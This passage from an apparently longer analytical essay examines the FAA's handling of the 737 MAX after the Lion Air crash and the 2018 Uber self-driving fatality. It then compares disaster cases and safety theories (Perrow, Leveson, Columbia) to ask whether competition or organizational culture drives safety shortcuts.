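Little evidence supported the figure of one crew failing in 100. One of the two responses in Boeing's 2012 simulator tests had been too slow, and one of the two Lion Air crews that faced the fault had crashed. If only 1% of crews fail, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts is about 2%. But a failure rate of one in two is probably too pessimistic for the months after the directive. The Lion Air crews had not read it, and the FAA was studying their flights only because one had ended in a crash.

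The FAA's figures also imply that MCAS would misfire fairly often. If 15 crashes represent 1% of misfires, there would be about 1,500 misfires over the life of the fleet. For 387 aircraft, that is about four a year, and each time the pilots would have to prevent a crash.

A good analysis would have shown the review board how much the risk estimate depended on the assumption about pilots. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA had no explicit guidance on how to account for uncertainty in these estimates. Staff only sometimes gave the review board alternative results based on different assumptions. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the experts who wrote the evaluation, according to The Columbian.

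### From six weeks to two years

The FAA was accepting more risk the longer the repair took. Six weeks after the meeting with the American Airlines pilots would have been 8 January 2019. Boeing later aimed for 12 April, which fell 33 days after the Ethiopian crash. The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, 103 weeks after the meeting.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Boeing official, who was talking only about changes to MCAS. After the second crash, regulators examined much more of the aircraft. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) says they identified seven safety issues connected with the two crashes. Boeing redesigned the software to use both flight control computers at once, and pilots from four airlines tested whether crews could handle the workload. The new training included simulator time, which Boeing had worked hard to avoid.

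In January 2020 Boeing found that the updated software, which had worked in simulators, stopped a test aircraft's flight computers from starting properly. Boeing also found that some electrical wires were too close together. It asked to leave them where they were, but the FAA refused.

Boeing had already missed its first estimate for the new software by two months before the Ethiopian crash. Regulators should be wary of accepting a risk for "a few weeks" when the manufacturer is still working out what to change. The FAA could have set a date after which no MAX could fly without the new software, which would have given Boeing a strong reason to give a realistic estimate.

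### The case for not grounding

Bahrami told the committee's staff that pilots are part of an aircraft's safety system and that the FAA relies on them to deal with many kinds of failure. He said Boeing had started on the permanent fix right after the crash. Dickson also said that pilots already trained for a runaway stabilizer and that the directive reminded them what to do.

This reasoning has some merit, because airlines could not operate if regulators grounded every aircraft with a fault that pilots might have to handle. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew had also shown that the procedure could work.

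An FAA representative quoted in the Washington Examiner's *'Clear from the beginning'* said an unsafe condition had been obvious from the start, but analyses like the one in December often overstate the danger. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its analysis agreed with the FAA's conclusions. According to HSToday, the inspector general later found that the FAA's response was consistent with its process for assessing risk after an accident.

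Dickson also testified that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it let the MAX keep flying. This claim is much less convincing, because he said in a later written answer that the agency knew a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. He also said the agency had decided by the time of the directive that Boeing would have to change the design.

### The case against

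After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots, as an interim measure, to recognize the problem quickly and use the right procedure. The strongest reason to ground the MAX instead was that this measure relied on pilots doing what the Lion Air pilots had not done.

Telling pilots about the fault improved their chances, but it did not make the emergency much easier to handle. The bulletin listed the warnings that a bad sensor could set off, but Boeing still hadn't tested how crews would cope with all of them at once. The inspector general found that the FAA lacked numerical data on how pilots react in unusual situations, so it had no good way to check its estimate of one in 100.

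The case for grounding also became stronger. In early November the FAA could reasonably have believed that Boeing's safety analysis was sound. By the end of December it knew that Boeing had not updated the analysis after redesigning MCAS. The committee's staff asked Bahrami whether this and other discoveries had raised serious red flags. He said they had not, because the design relied on pilots to intervene.

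Short of grounding the fleet, the FAA could have required a simulator session on MCAS failures or stopped Boeing from delivering more MAXs until the new software was ready. Boeing delivered nearly 150 MAXs between the two crashes, which increased the number of people at risk. Either measure would have cost much less than a grounding, though a shortage of MAX simulators would have made quick training difficult.

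### Was the decision commercial?

Boeing had a financial interest in keeping the MAX in service. By early 2019 it was building 737s at a rate of 52 a month, and it did not slow down until April. Ed Pierson, the manager who had complained about the Renton factory, wrote to Boeing's board on 19 February to repeat his concerns and received no reply. Muilenburg later told Congress that Boeing faced competitive pressure every day, but that this pressure "never, never takes priority over safety".

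The clearest sign of commercial influence is Boeing's training proposal of 30 January. Three months after a crash in which pilots had failed to control MCAS, Boeing was still arguing for minimum training. The letter does not mention cost, so even here the motive is an inference from Boeing's earlier efforts to avoid simulator training.

The evidence about the FAA is weaker. Before returning to the agency in 2017, Bahrami worked for a trade association that represents Boeing. He told the committee's staff that he didn't recall discussing the MAX with Boeing between the crashes. But emails show that a Boeing vice president asked on 24 January to talk to him about Lion Air, and they scheduled a call for the next day. It is unclear whether the call took place.

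The committee's staff quoted no document in which an FAA official argued that the MAX should keep flying because of Boeing's sales or the race with Airbus. Such a document could exist, because the FAA refused to hand over its internal messages about the December risk analysis. But foreign regulators, who had less reason to protect Boeing, also let the MAX fly until the second crash. They may have trusted the FAA's judgment, but their inaction makes it less likely that the FAA let the MAX keep flying mainly out of loyalty to Boeing.

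Officials most likely kept the MAX flying because they believed the pilots could cope, and because the high cost of a grounding discouraged them from questioning that belief. A grounding would have been expensive even without competition from Airbus. Competition did more to create the original problem, by encouraging Boeing to limit training and play down MCAS, than to keep the MAX in the air after the first crash.

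Grounding the fleet until Boeing had fixed MCAS would have saved the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight. Better training might have saved them too, especially if it had taught pilots to control their speed before cutting off the electric trim.

### What happened to Boeing

The grounding cost Boeing far more than a few months of caution would have. Boeing cut production to 42 aircraft a month in April 2019 and stopped it entirely from January to May 2020, with about 400 undelivered MAXs in storage. Muilenburg lost his job in December 2019. Carlsmith estimates the direct costs at $20 billion, about 50 times the likely maximum cost of the simulator discount for Southwest.

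Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. One provision requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. In February 2021 the inspector general made 14 further recommendations. The FAA accepted all of them, but Gates reported that the agency expected to take almost five years to act on many of them.

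On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Nobody was seriously hurt. The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day, much faster than it had acted after the 2018 or 2019 crash. The cause was poor assembly, the kind of problem Pierson had warned about, not MCAS. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's report *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories was ineffective.

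In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company paid more than $2.5 billion and met certain conditions. Most of the money was compensation for airlines. A jury acquitted Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud in March 2022.

After the door-panel accident, the department said Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms in December 2024. In 2025 the department offered a new deal, worth about $1.1 billion, that did not require a guilty plea. The judge criticized it but dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. Lawyers for some of the victims' families said they would appeal.

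## Uber's self-driving test car, 2018

Uber tested its self-driving cars on public roads with one person behind the wheel, assuming that person would take over in an emergency. The FAA similarly let the 737 MAX keep flying because it believed pilots would cope if the software failed. At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

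The best account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's records and video of Vasquez. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the shared habits that determine whether people in an organization raise, hear and act on safety concerns. Arizona had barely supervised the tests. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk and had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

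### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber's software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted its path. The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, but never labelled her a pedestrian.

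| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Still or along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Still, partly in the car's way |
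| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for that kind of object. Whenever Herzberg's label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a newly detected object. An "other" object had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software didn't predict until 1.2 seconds before impact that she would enter the car's path.

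Even if the software had recognized her as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing between crosswalks. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian. Yet Uber knew that people jaywalk. It used motorized dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered jaywalkers during tests. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list argued in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* that any proper hazard review would have found the gap.

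### Why the car didn't brake

When the software recognized the emergency, it waited a second before doing anything, a delay Uber called "action suppression". The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over, though no alert sounded. Uber said it was worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently.

After that second, the software would brake hard only if braking could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gently. Vasquez took the wheel almost at the moment of impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

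Uber's choice to delay braking probably mattered less than the software's failure to predict Herzberg's path. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the road surface allowed, and had limited how quickly the braking could build up, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full force. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, under those limits, the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles an hour if it had started braking without the delay. But 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 150 feet away and could have stopped in about 140 feet, so a correct prediction at that point would have been enough to avoid hitting her.

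The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that their radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the car's brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times, varying how Herzberg walked. The factory system avoided her in 17 runs and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from this result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, tested a real XC90 with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed down considerably.

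### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other used a laptop to note anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier, and gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, kept two people in each car.

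While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

Uber could have expected some operators to lose concentration. The NTSB cited decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times. Uber also had a specific warning, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine of them. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem, although watching more would have cost Uber very little.

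Uber's self-driving unit had over 1,000 employees, but none worked full-time on managing the risks of road tests. It had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. No regulator provided that oversight either, and Arizona didn't even require companies to apply before testing a self-driving car with someone inside.

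An Uber manager raised concerns just days before the crash, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) identifies him as Robbie Miller and reports that his email warned Uber's leaders about frequent accidents.

Uber's records give a milder impression. They list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. Miller's email came too late for Uber to change much before the fatal crash on 18 March, but he wrote it without hindsight.

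### The race with Waymo

Uber's main rival was Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009. In 2017 Waymo sued Uber, claiming that a former Waymo engineer, Anthony Levandowski, had downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files before founding a start-up that Uber bought, according to ABS-CBN's *Uber vs Google*. The case went to trial in February 2018, about six weeks before the crash, and the companies settled within days.

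Travis Kalanick, Uber's former chief executive, testified that he had thought Uber was lagging and had planned to hire Levandowski to catch up (Reuters, *Kalanick takes the stand in Waymo trial*, 2018). He called leadership in driverless cars "existential" for Uber (Bayles, *Kalanick Tells Jury Self-Driving Cars Are 'Winner-Take-All'*, 2018). He reasoned that Google meant to start its own ride-hailing service (Associated Press, 2018), and a service without drivers could have undercut Uber's.

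In messages to Kalanick, Levandowski wrote that they needed to win the race and that he wanted a strategy "to take all the shortcuts we can". Hawkins quotes the messages in *The Waymo v. Uber trial has shaken my confidence in self-driving cars*.

These statements are good evidence that Uber was racing Waymo, since Levandowski wrote his before the crash and Kalanick testified under oath. They are weaker evidence about safety, because Levandowski didn't say which shortcuts he meant and may have been referring to ways to get the technology sooner. Levandowski had also left Uber, and Kalanick had lost his job as chief executive, before the company removed the second operator.

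The evidence about Uber's targets for 2018 comes mostly from one New York Times investigation, which was based on 100 pages of company documents and two unnamed people. Many other outlets summarized it. Uber hoped to offer driverless rides to the public by the end of the year, but that goal was slipping, according to *Uber suffered from self-driving car problems before Sunday's fatal crash*. Employees were also anxious to impress the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a test ride planned for April, Business Insider reported. He had considered closing the project, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*.

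Uber's cars were struggling to average 13 miles before an operator had to intervene. Waymo reported an average of nearly 5,600 miles in California, according to Slashdot's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the cars drove on different roads and a cautious company may tell its operators to take over more often. But 13 miles was Uber's own target, and its cars were having trouble meeting it when the company had already halved the number of people watching them. Gonzalez's *Uber's Autonomous Cars Struggled Before Arizona Crash, Report Says* says Uber did this to increase its test mileage, although the company maintained that safety was its primary concern.

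A later Business Insider investigation linked the limits on the car's braking to a deadline. According to a summary in Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault*, managers pressed engineers to tune the car for a smoother ride before a year-end demonstration, which meant it could not react to everything it detected. Insiders also told Business Insider that Uber had forbidden the car to brake hard in an emergency. Their account fits Uber's explanation about false alarms, since needless braking is dangerous and uncomfortable. But the insiders were unnamed and spoke after a death that many colleagues blamed entirely on Vasquez.

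The blog post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* partly agrees with those colleagues. It argues that all prototypes make dangerous mistakes, so the main fault was a poor system for supervising the car, and bad software was secondary.

As is normal for its inquiries, the NTSB did not rely on any of the evidence about rivalry. Its report mentions Waymo once, in a footnote about California permits, and does not discuss the trial or Uber's plans for 2018. The closest thing to a commercial motive in the report is Uber's remark about running more test cars.

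Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber had dropped the second operator partly because the tests were going so well. A wish for more mileage fits the documents reported by the New York Times better. Vasquez's route was an 11.2-mile loop, so a car that managed 13 miles between interventions would have needed help on most laps.

### Nine months off the road

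Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test there. Khosrowshahi eventually told employees that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*.

Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour. It put two people in each car again, and a camera triggered a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for jaywalkers, and braked without the one-second delay, even when braking could only soften a collision. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking should take priority, which solved the technical problems with keeping the factory system on.

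Uber simulated the crash with its new software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the fault, but weaker evidence of how the car would handle an unfamiliar situation, because the engineers had just spent months studying this crash.

The unit also gained a separate safety department, led by people with long experience in the field. Uber expected to need four to five years to put its full safety management system in place, but it gave up the unit before then. ABC15 reported that Uber's executives had been split since 2018, with some wanting to find partners or sell the unit. In December 2020 Uber agreed to transfer the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, and to invest $400 million in Aurora.

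### A trained system that left a record

The Tempe crash is a closer parallel to frontier AI than the earlier disasters are, because the first failure was in a system that had learned to recognize objects from examples. The system classified Herzberg as a vehicle, though engineers had not written a rule that made it do so. The NTSB accepted that such mistakes are normal in this kind of software and criticized Uber for not preparing for them.

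Investigators could trace the failure in steps of a tenth of a second because Uber's software had recorded each label, prediction and planned action in categories that people had chosen and could read. Such a record is harder to get from a general-purpose AI model. Even so, Uber's records show only that the software mislabelled Herzberg, and the NTSB report does not explain why it assigned those labels.

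Uber didn't need that explanation to make the car much safer. The rule that erased the pedestrian's earlier positions, the delay and the disabled automatic emergency braking were all ordinary design decisions that engineers could reverse directly.

### More testing, with less protection

Uber was competing with Waymo and aimed to offer driverless rides by the end of 2018. Unusually, its haste led to more testing. Uber needed road miles to improve its software, and it got more of them by having fewer people watch each car. It cut short the work that should have made those tests safe, such as reviewing foreseeable hazards and regularly checking on operators.

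Uber's statement to the NTSB is fairly strong evidence that it removed the second operator to expand testing. Competition with Waymo is a plausible reason for that decision, but the evidence is indirect. Uber's leaders thought they had to catch up, and more test cars were an obvious way to do it, but no known document gives competition with Waymo as the reason for using one operator. The disabled Volvo brakes have a technical explanation, and no evidence links the lack of a safety division to a deadline. Both could have happened at a young company with no rival.

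Any of several missing precautions would probably have saved Herzberg. Software that kept a record of her earlier positions could have braked in time, and the Volvo's own braking system very likely could have too. A second operator with a laptop might not have seen her in the dark, but Vasquez would have found it much harder to watch television with a colleague in the next seat.

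## Competition or organizational culture: what explains the cases

Uber was trying to catch up with a rival and had no safety division, and either fact could explain why it put one person in each test car instead of two. Most of the earlier cases could also be explained by either competition or organizational culture. The table briefly answers the four questions for each case. Its last column rates the evidence that competition was responsible, rather than a deadline or the ordinary cost of delay.

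| Case | What set the pace | What people cut short | Evidence linking the two | Would the missing step have prevented the harm? | Case for competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R101 | A minister's travel date | The full trial and inspection | Strong | Uncertain | Weak |
| Comet's return to service | Probably the cost of idle aircraft | The search for a cause | Suggestive | Yes, for the Naples flight | Weak |
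| Ford Pinto | Volkswagen and Japanese carmakers | Acting on crash tests | Mixed | For some victims | Mixed |
| Challenger | NASA's flight schedule | The response to O-ring damage | Fairly good | Very probably | Weak |
| Note 7 replacements | The recall, perhaps Apple | Checks on the new batteries | Strong for haste, thin for Apple | Probably | Mixed |
| 737 MAX design | Airbus | Disclosure of MCAS, a new failure analysis | Strong for disclosure, circumstantial for the analysis | Possibly | Strong in part |
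| 737 MAX after the first crash | The cost of a grounding | Grounding until the fix | Weak | Yes | Weak |
| Uber | Waymo and a year-end target | Hazard reviews, the second operator | Fairly good for more testing, indirect for Waymo | Probably | Mixed |

The 737 MAX is the only case with strong evidence that a rival changed what engineers built. That evidence covers the decisions to update an old aircraft and play down MCAS, but not the decision to use a single sensor. Ford, Samsung and Uber all had competitors, but no known document from the time shows anyone dropping a precaution because of competition. R101 and Challenger flew on schedules that officials had set themselves.

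Every disaster in the table involved some pressure to hurry or save money. This is weaker evidence that such pressure causes disasters than it seems, because these cases became famous partly as stories about haste, and the table leaves out the many rushed projects that ended well.

### The case for rivalry

The best argument for blaming rivalry is that it has most of its effect before engineers make safety decisions. Competition with Airbus led Boeing to put large engines on an old aircraft, promise airlines little retraining, and deliver it soon. Engineers then dealt with the problems this created, and nobody needed to mention Airbus when deciding how MCAS should work. On this view, we shouldn't expect to find a memo telling someone to skip a test because Airbus is ahead, even if rivalry contributed to the disaster.

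NASA's choice of Thiokol's low bid for the boosters in 1973 is a similar example. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA's selection officials thought the technical weaknesses in the bid would be easy to correct, and that choosing another company would cost appreciably more. They also praised the joint with two O-rings, partly for its low cost. Thiokol had based its booster on the Air Force's reliable Titan rocket, in which tightly fitting insulation helped keep hot gas away from the seal. In Thiokol's version, only putty protected the O-rings, which had to withstand most of the pressure. So price competition helped put that joint on the shuttle 13 years before the argument about launching in cold weather, though a more expensive bidder might not have built a better one.

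Competition could explain almost any company's disaster, because nearly every company has rivals. But most companies never cause a disaster, so an argument based on competition also has to explain why one competitor did and another didn't.

R101's rival, R100, didn't crash. Its builder was working for a fixed price and had commercial worries too, but the contract required a series of trials. The Air Ministry was both builder and customer for R101, at Cardington, and also issued the permits to fly. That difference probably mattered more than the competition between the two airships, although R100 made only one long voyage and came home damaged, so it may just have been luckier.

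Airbus put new engines on the A320 before Boeing did the same with the 737, and the A320neo had no disaster like the MAX's. Airbus had an easier job because the A320 was a newer design that sat higher off the ground. It also moved first, while Boeing had to respond within months or lose American Airlines' order.

Neither race was enough to cause a disaster by itself. Competition may be most dangerous for whoever is behind. Players in the laboratory race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and Boeing, Ford and Uber were trying to catch up. But De Havilland was well ahead of its rivals when the Comet returned to service.

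### Warnings that didn't reach the top

The first evidence for the cultural explanation is that warnings did not reach the people who needed them. Nobody passed the note about R101's weak cover to the ministry. Ford's recall office first voted without knowing about the crash tests. Reinartz kept the Thiokol engineers' objections from his superiors. At least four Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the ten-second simulator test, and there is no sign that any of them told the agency.

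Sometimes a warning got lost even when there was no urgent deadline. In February 1979, the shuttle's first flight was still two years away. That month Leon Ray, the Marshall engineer who had objected to the booster joint, visited two O-ring manufacturers. Staff at one of them told him that the gap was larger than any they had dealt with and that NASA should consider a different type of seal. The Rogers Commission found no record that anyone told Thiokol about the visits, and the design stayed the same.

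Blocked communication explains the Comet and the Note 7 less well. De Havilland, the airline and the regulators worked together on the Elba crash, and all of them were wrongly confident in the cabin. At Samsung, an engineer could openly call for a full recall. The company hadn't checked the replacement batteries well enough to find a problem, and there is no sign that anyone suppressed a warning about them.

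Explanations based on culture can also be circular, because people can easily infer a bad culture from an accident and then cite the accident as proof of it. Such an explanation is more convincing when evidence of the habits predates the accident, as Boeing's 2016 survey about undue pressure did.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a bleaker explanation after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) summarizes his explanation and then criticizes it. Perrow thought some technologies were dangerous because they combined interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, with tight coupling, where a fault spreads before anyone has time to understand it and step in. In a system with both properties, a small failure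 sets off others, and the operators misread what is happening. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable in such systems, not because they were common. Backups can make matters worse because they add complexity and encourage people to take risks.

If Perrow is right, even a careful organization with no competitors will eventually have such an accident. MCAS fits his description fairly well, because one bad sensor could set off several misleading warnings at once, and the pilots had to work out what was wrong while fighting the controls. Challenger supports his point about backups, because the second O-ring made managers more confident that the shuttle would survive if the first one failed.

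But most of the other machines failed in simpler ways. The Comet's cabin cracked, for example, and the Pinto's fuel tank was punctured. In several cases, people had seen signs of trouble months or years earlier, so they had plenty of time to respond.

Leveson and colleagues also argue that Perrow's theory makes poor predictions about whole industries. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crash. Mining scores relatively low on his scale but has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' complexity partly by how often they failed, which would make his argument circular.

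Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others replied to Perrow that some organizations handle hazardous technology for years with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and credited habits such as worrying about small failures and prioritizing safety. Leveson and colleagues think this group misread its examples too. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately kept the coupling loose. They divided the airspace into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct a mistake.

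Leveson and her colleagues were promoting their own approach, but this point about design weakens Perrow's pessimism. Engineers can often choose how much slack to leave in a system. But slack usually makes a system less efficient, so competition gives engineers a reason to remove it.

### Leveson's account of how safeguards erode

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, combines pressure and culture in a single explanation. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she treats safety as a problem of control. Designers, managers and regulators set limits on how a system may behave, and accidents happen when they fail to enforce those limits. Enforcement tends to weaken over time as people who need to save time or money find small efficiencies that each seem reasonable to them, and nobody sees the combined effect. She cites Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, who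 argued that organizations in aggressively competitive markets gradually move towards the edge of safe operation.

Leveson's example is the chemical plant at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak in 1984 caused what she calls the worst industrial accident in history. Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary had stopped refrigeration at the plant, postponed maintenance and cut the workforce. Then a worker left out a safety disk while washing some pipes. A similar leak the year before had done much less damage. Leveson thinks that if the disk had been in place, something else would have triggered an accident.

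On this account, competition is one source of a steady pressure to save, and the safety culture determines how far that pressure goes before someone resists. This would explain why people so rarely cite a rival in memos to justify cutting safety. If safety erodes through many small savings, no single decision is big enough to need that justification.

Uber is a good example of gradually letting safeguards lapse, since it removed the second operator and then seldom watched the recordings of the one who remained. NASA's growing tolerance of O-ring damage is another. R101 fits less well, because its final trial was shortened within days to meet a deadline. The Comet hardly fits, because de Havilland hadn't let an old safeguard lapse.

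Leveson's explanation is so broad that it is hard to disprove. She illustrates the general difficulty with an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot meant to select a radio beacon called Rozo but typed only "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon and turned the aircraft towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the mistake, from the crew's hurry to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Each is plausible and sufficient by itself, so an investigator's choice among them may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

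Even a company with time to spare might miss some dangers. Leveson (2026) notes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and that their assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete. A conventional search for failed parts could easily miss a problem like MCAS, where the software worked as designed.

### Columbia had a deadline but no close rival

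On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. Just over 80 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. In *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

By then NASA no longer had the rivals that might once have hurried it. After the Challenger accident, President Reagan had stopped it from launching private satellites, so it no longer competed with Ariane for those customers. When the Cold War ended, NASA lost the Soviet Union as a competitor and, as a result, its best argument for a bigger budget. It kept its ambitious plans even as the shuttle programme's purchasing power fell by 40% in a decade.

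The pressure now came from a deadline for the International Space Station, which was late and over budget. NASA needed to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep a promise. It planned to launch a section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004, which by late 2002 meant ten flights in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the day. The station's parts had to go up in a fixed order, and one worker said that a week's delay to one flight could grow to a couple of months. NASA's timetable had created the kind of tight coupling that Perrow described.

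In October 2002 foam from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters. Managers had classed every earlier foam loss they knew of from that spot as an in-flight anomaly, but they put this one in a less serious category. They also let the next shuttle fly before an explanation was due, and later postponed it until after Columbia's flight. While Columbia was in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, wrote that the rationale for flying with the problem "was lousy then and still is". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that she was mostly worried about the next launch.

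In *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, Cowing (2003) quotes Harold Gehman, chairman of the Columbia accident board, as saying that every manager had denied any schedule pressure, while the workers all reported a lot of it. The board thought the evidence favoured the workers. This is a good reason to give little weight to executives' denials in other cases, such as Muilenburg's claim that competition never came before safety at Boeing.

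The schedule can't fully explain how NASA handled the foam, because debris had hit the shuttle on every flight and NASA had become used to it well before choosing the date for Node 2. The board said only that the schedule "may well have subtly influenced" managers' handling of the foam. The board had also set out to find organizational causes, which made it more likely to find some.

Still, Columbia is strong evidence that schedule pressure and a weak safety culture can persist without a competitor. NASA had replaced managers and reorganized the shuttle programme after Challenger, but by 2003 the old habits had returned. Rivalry may have helped form one of those habits, NASA's "can-do" attitude, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced to the race to the Moon. Workers said this attitude made people reluctant to admit that they couldn't meet a date.

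### Did a merger change Boeing?

Some people blame the 737 MAX crashes on a change in Boeing's culture that began with its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, 14 years before it launched the plane. McDonnell Douglas's chief executive, Harry Stonecipher, became Boeing's president. Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago in 2001. In 2004 Stonecipher told the Chicago Tribune that he had meant to change the company's culture "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Current and former employees told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that costs and production schedules had slowly replaced engineering and safety as the main concerns.

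Stonecipher made his remark long before the crashes, so it is good evidence of his intentions, but weaker evidence that he succeeded or that the change led to MCAS. The employees contacted the committee after the crashes, and those unhappy with Boeing had more reason to do so. The merged company also built the KC-46 tanker, which had a safer version of MCAS, though perhaps only because the Air Force demanded more than airlines did.

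The 787 fits the cultural explanation better. Boeing designed it from scratch after the merger, and regulators grounded it in January 2013 after two battery fires. The NTSB found that Boeing had made faulty safety assumptions and the FAA had overseen it poorly, and investigators later found much the same with the MAX. So if Boeing had ignored the A320neo and designed a new small airliner, that aircraft might have had serious faults too.

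Airbus probably did not cause the cultural change. Stonecipher explained it by saying that people invest in a company to make money, which is pressure from shareholders, not from a rival. The economist William Lazonick, whom the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites, found that Boeing paid $17.4 billion in dividends and spent $43.1 billion buying back shares from 2013 to 2019. He suggested that this may have left too little for testing and safety analysis. The total is about six times the estimated cost of a new airliner. Competition from Airbus could make Boeing short of time, but it clearly had the money for more safety work.

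### Three first corrections that failed

The Comet, the Note 7 and the 737 MAX each failed again after a first attempt to deal with the danger, however well the first failure was understood. When Comet passenger flights resumed, nobody knew why the first plane had crashed, and another crashed 16 days later. Samsung had correctly identified a fault in its original batteries, but one of the replacement phones caught fire on a plane within three weeks of the official American recall. Boeing and the FAA understood the basic fault in the MAX about a week after the Lion Air crash, but a second MAX crashed four months after they told pilots how to handle it.

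In all three cases, people hadn't tested the correction well enough, whether it was a set of modifications, a new battery or an instruction to pilots.

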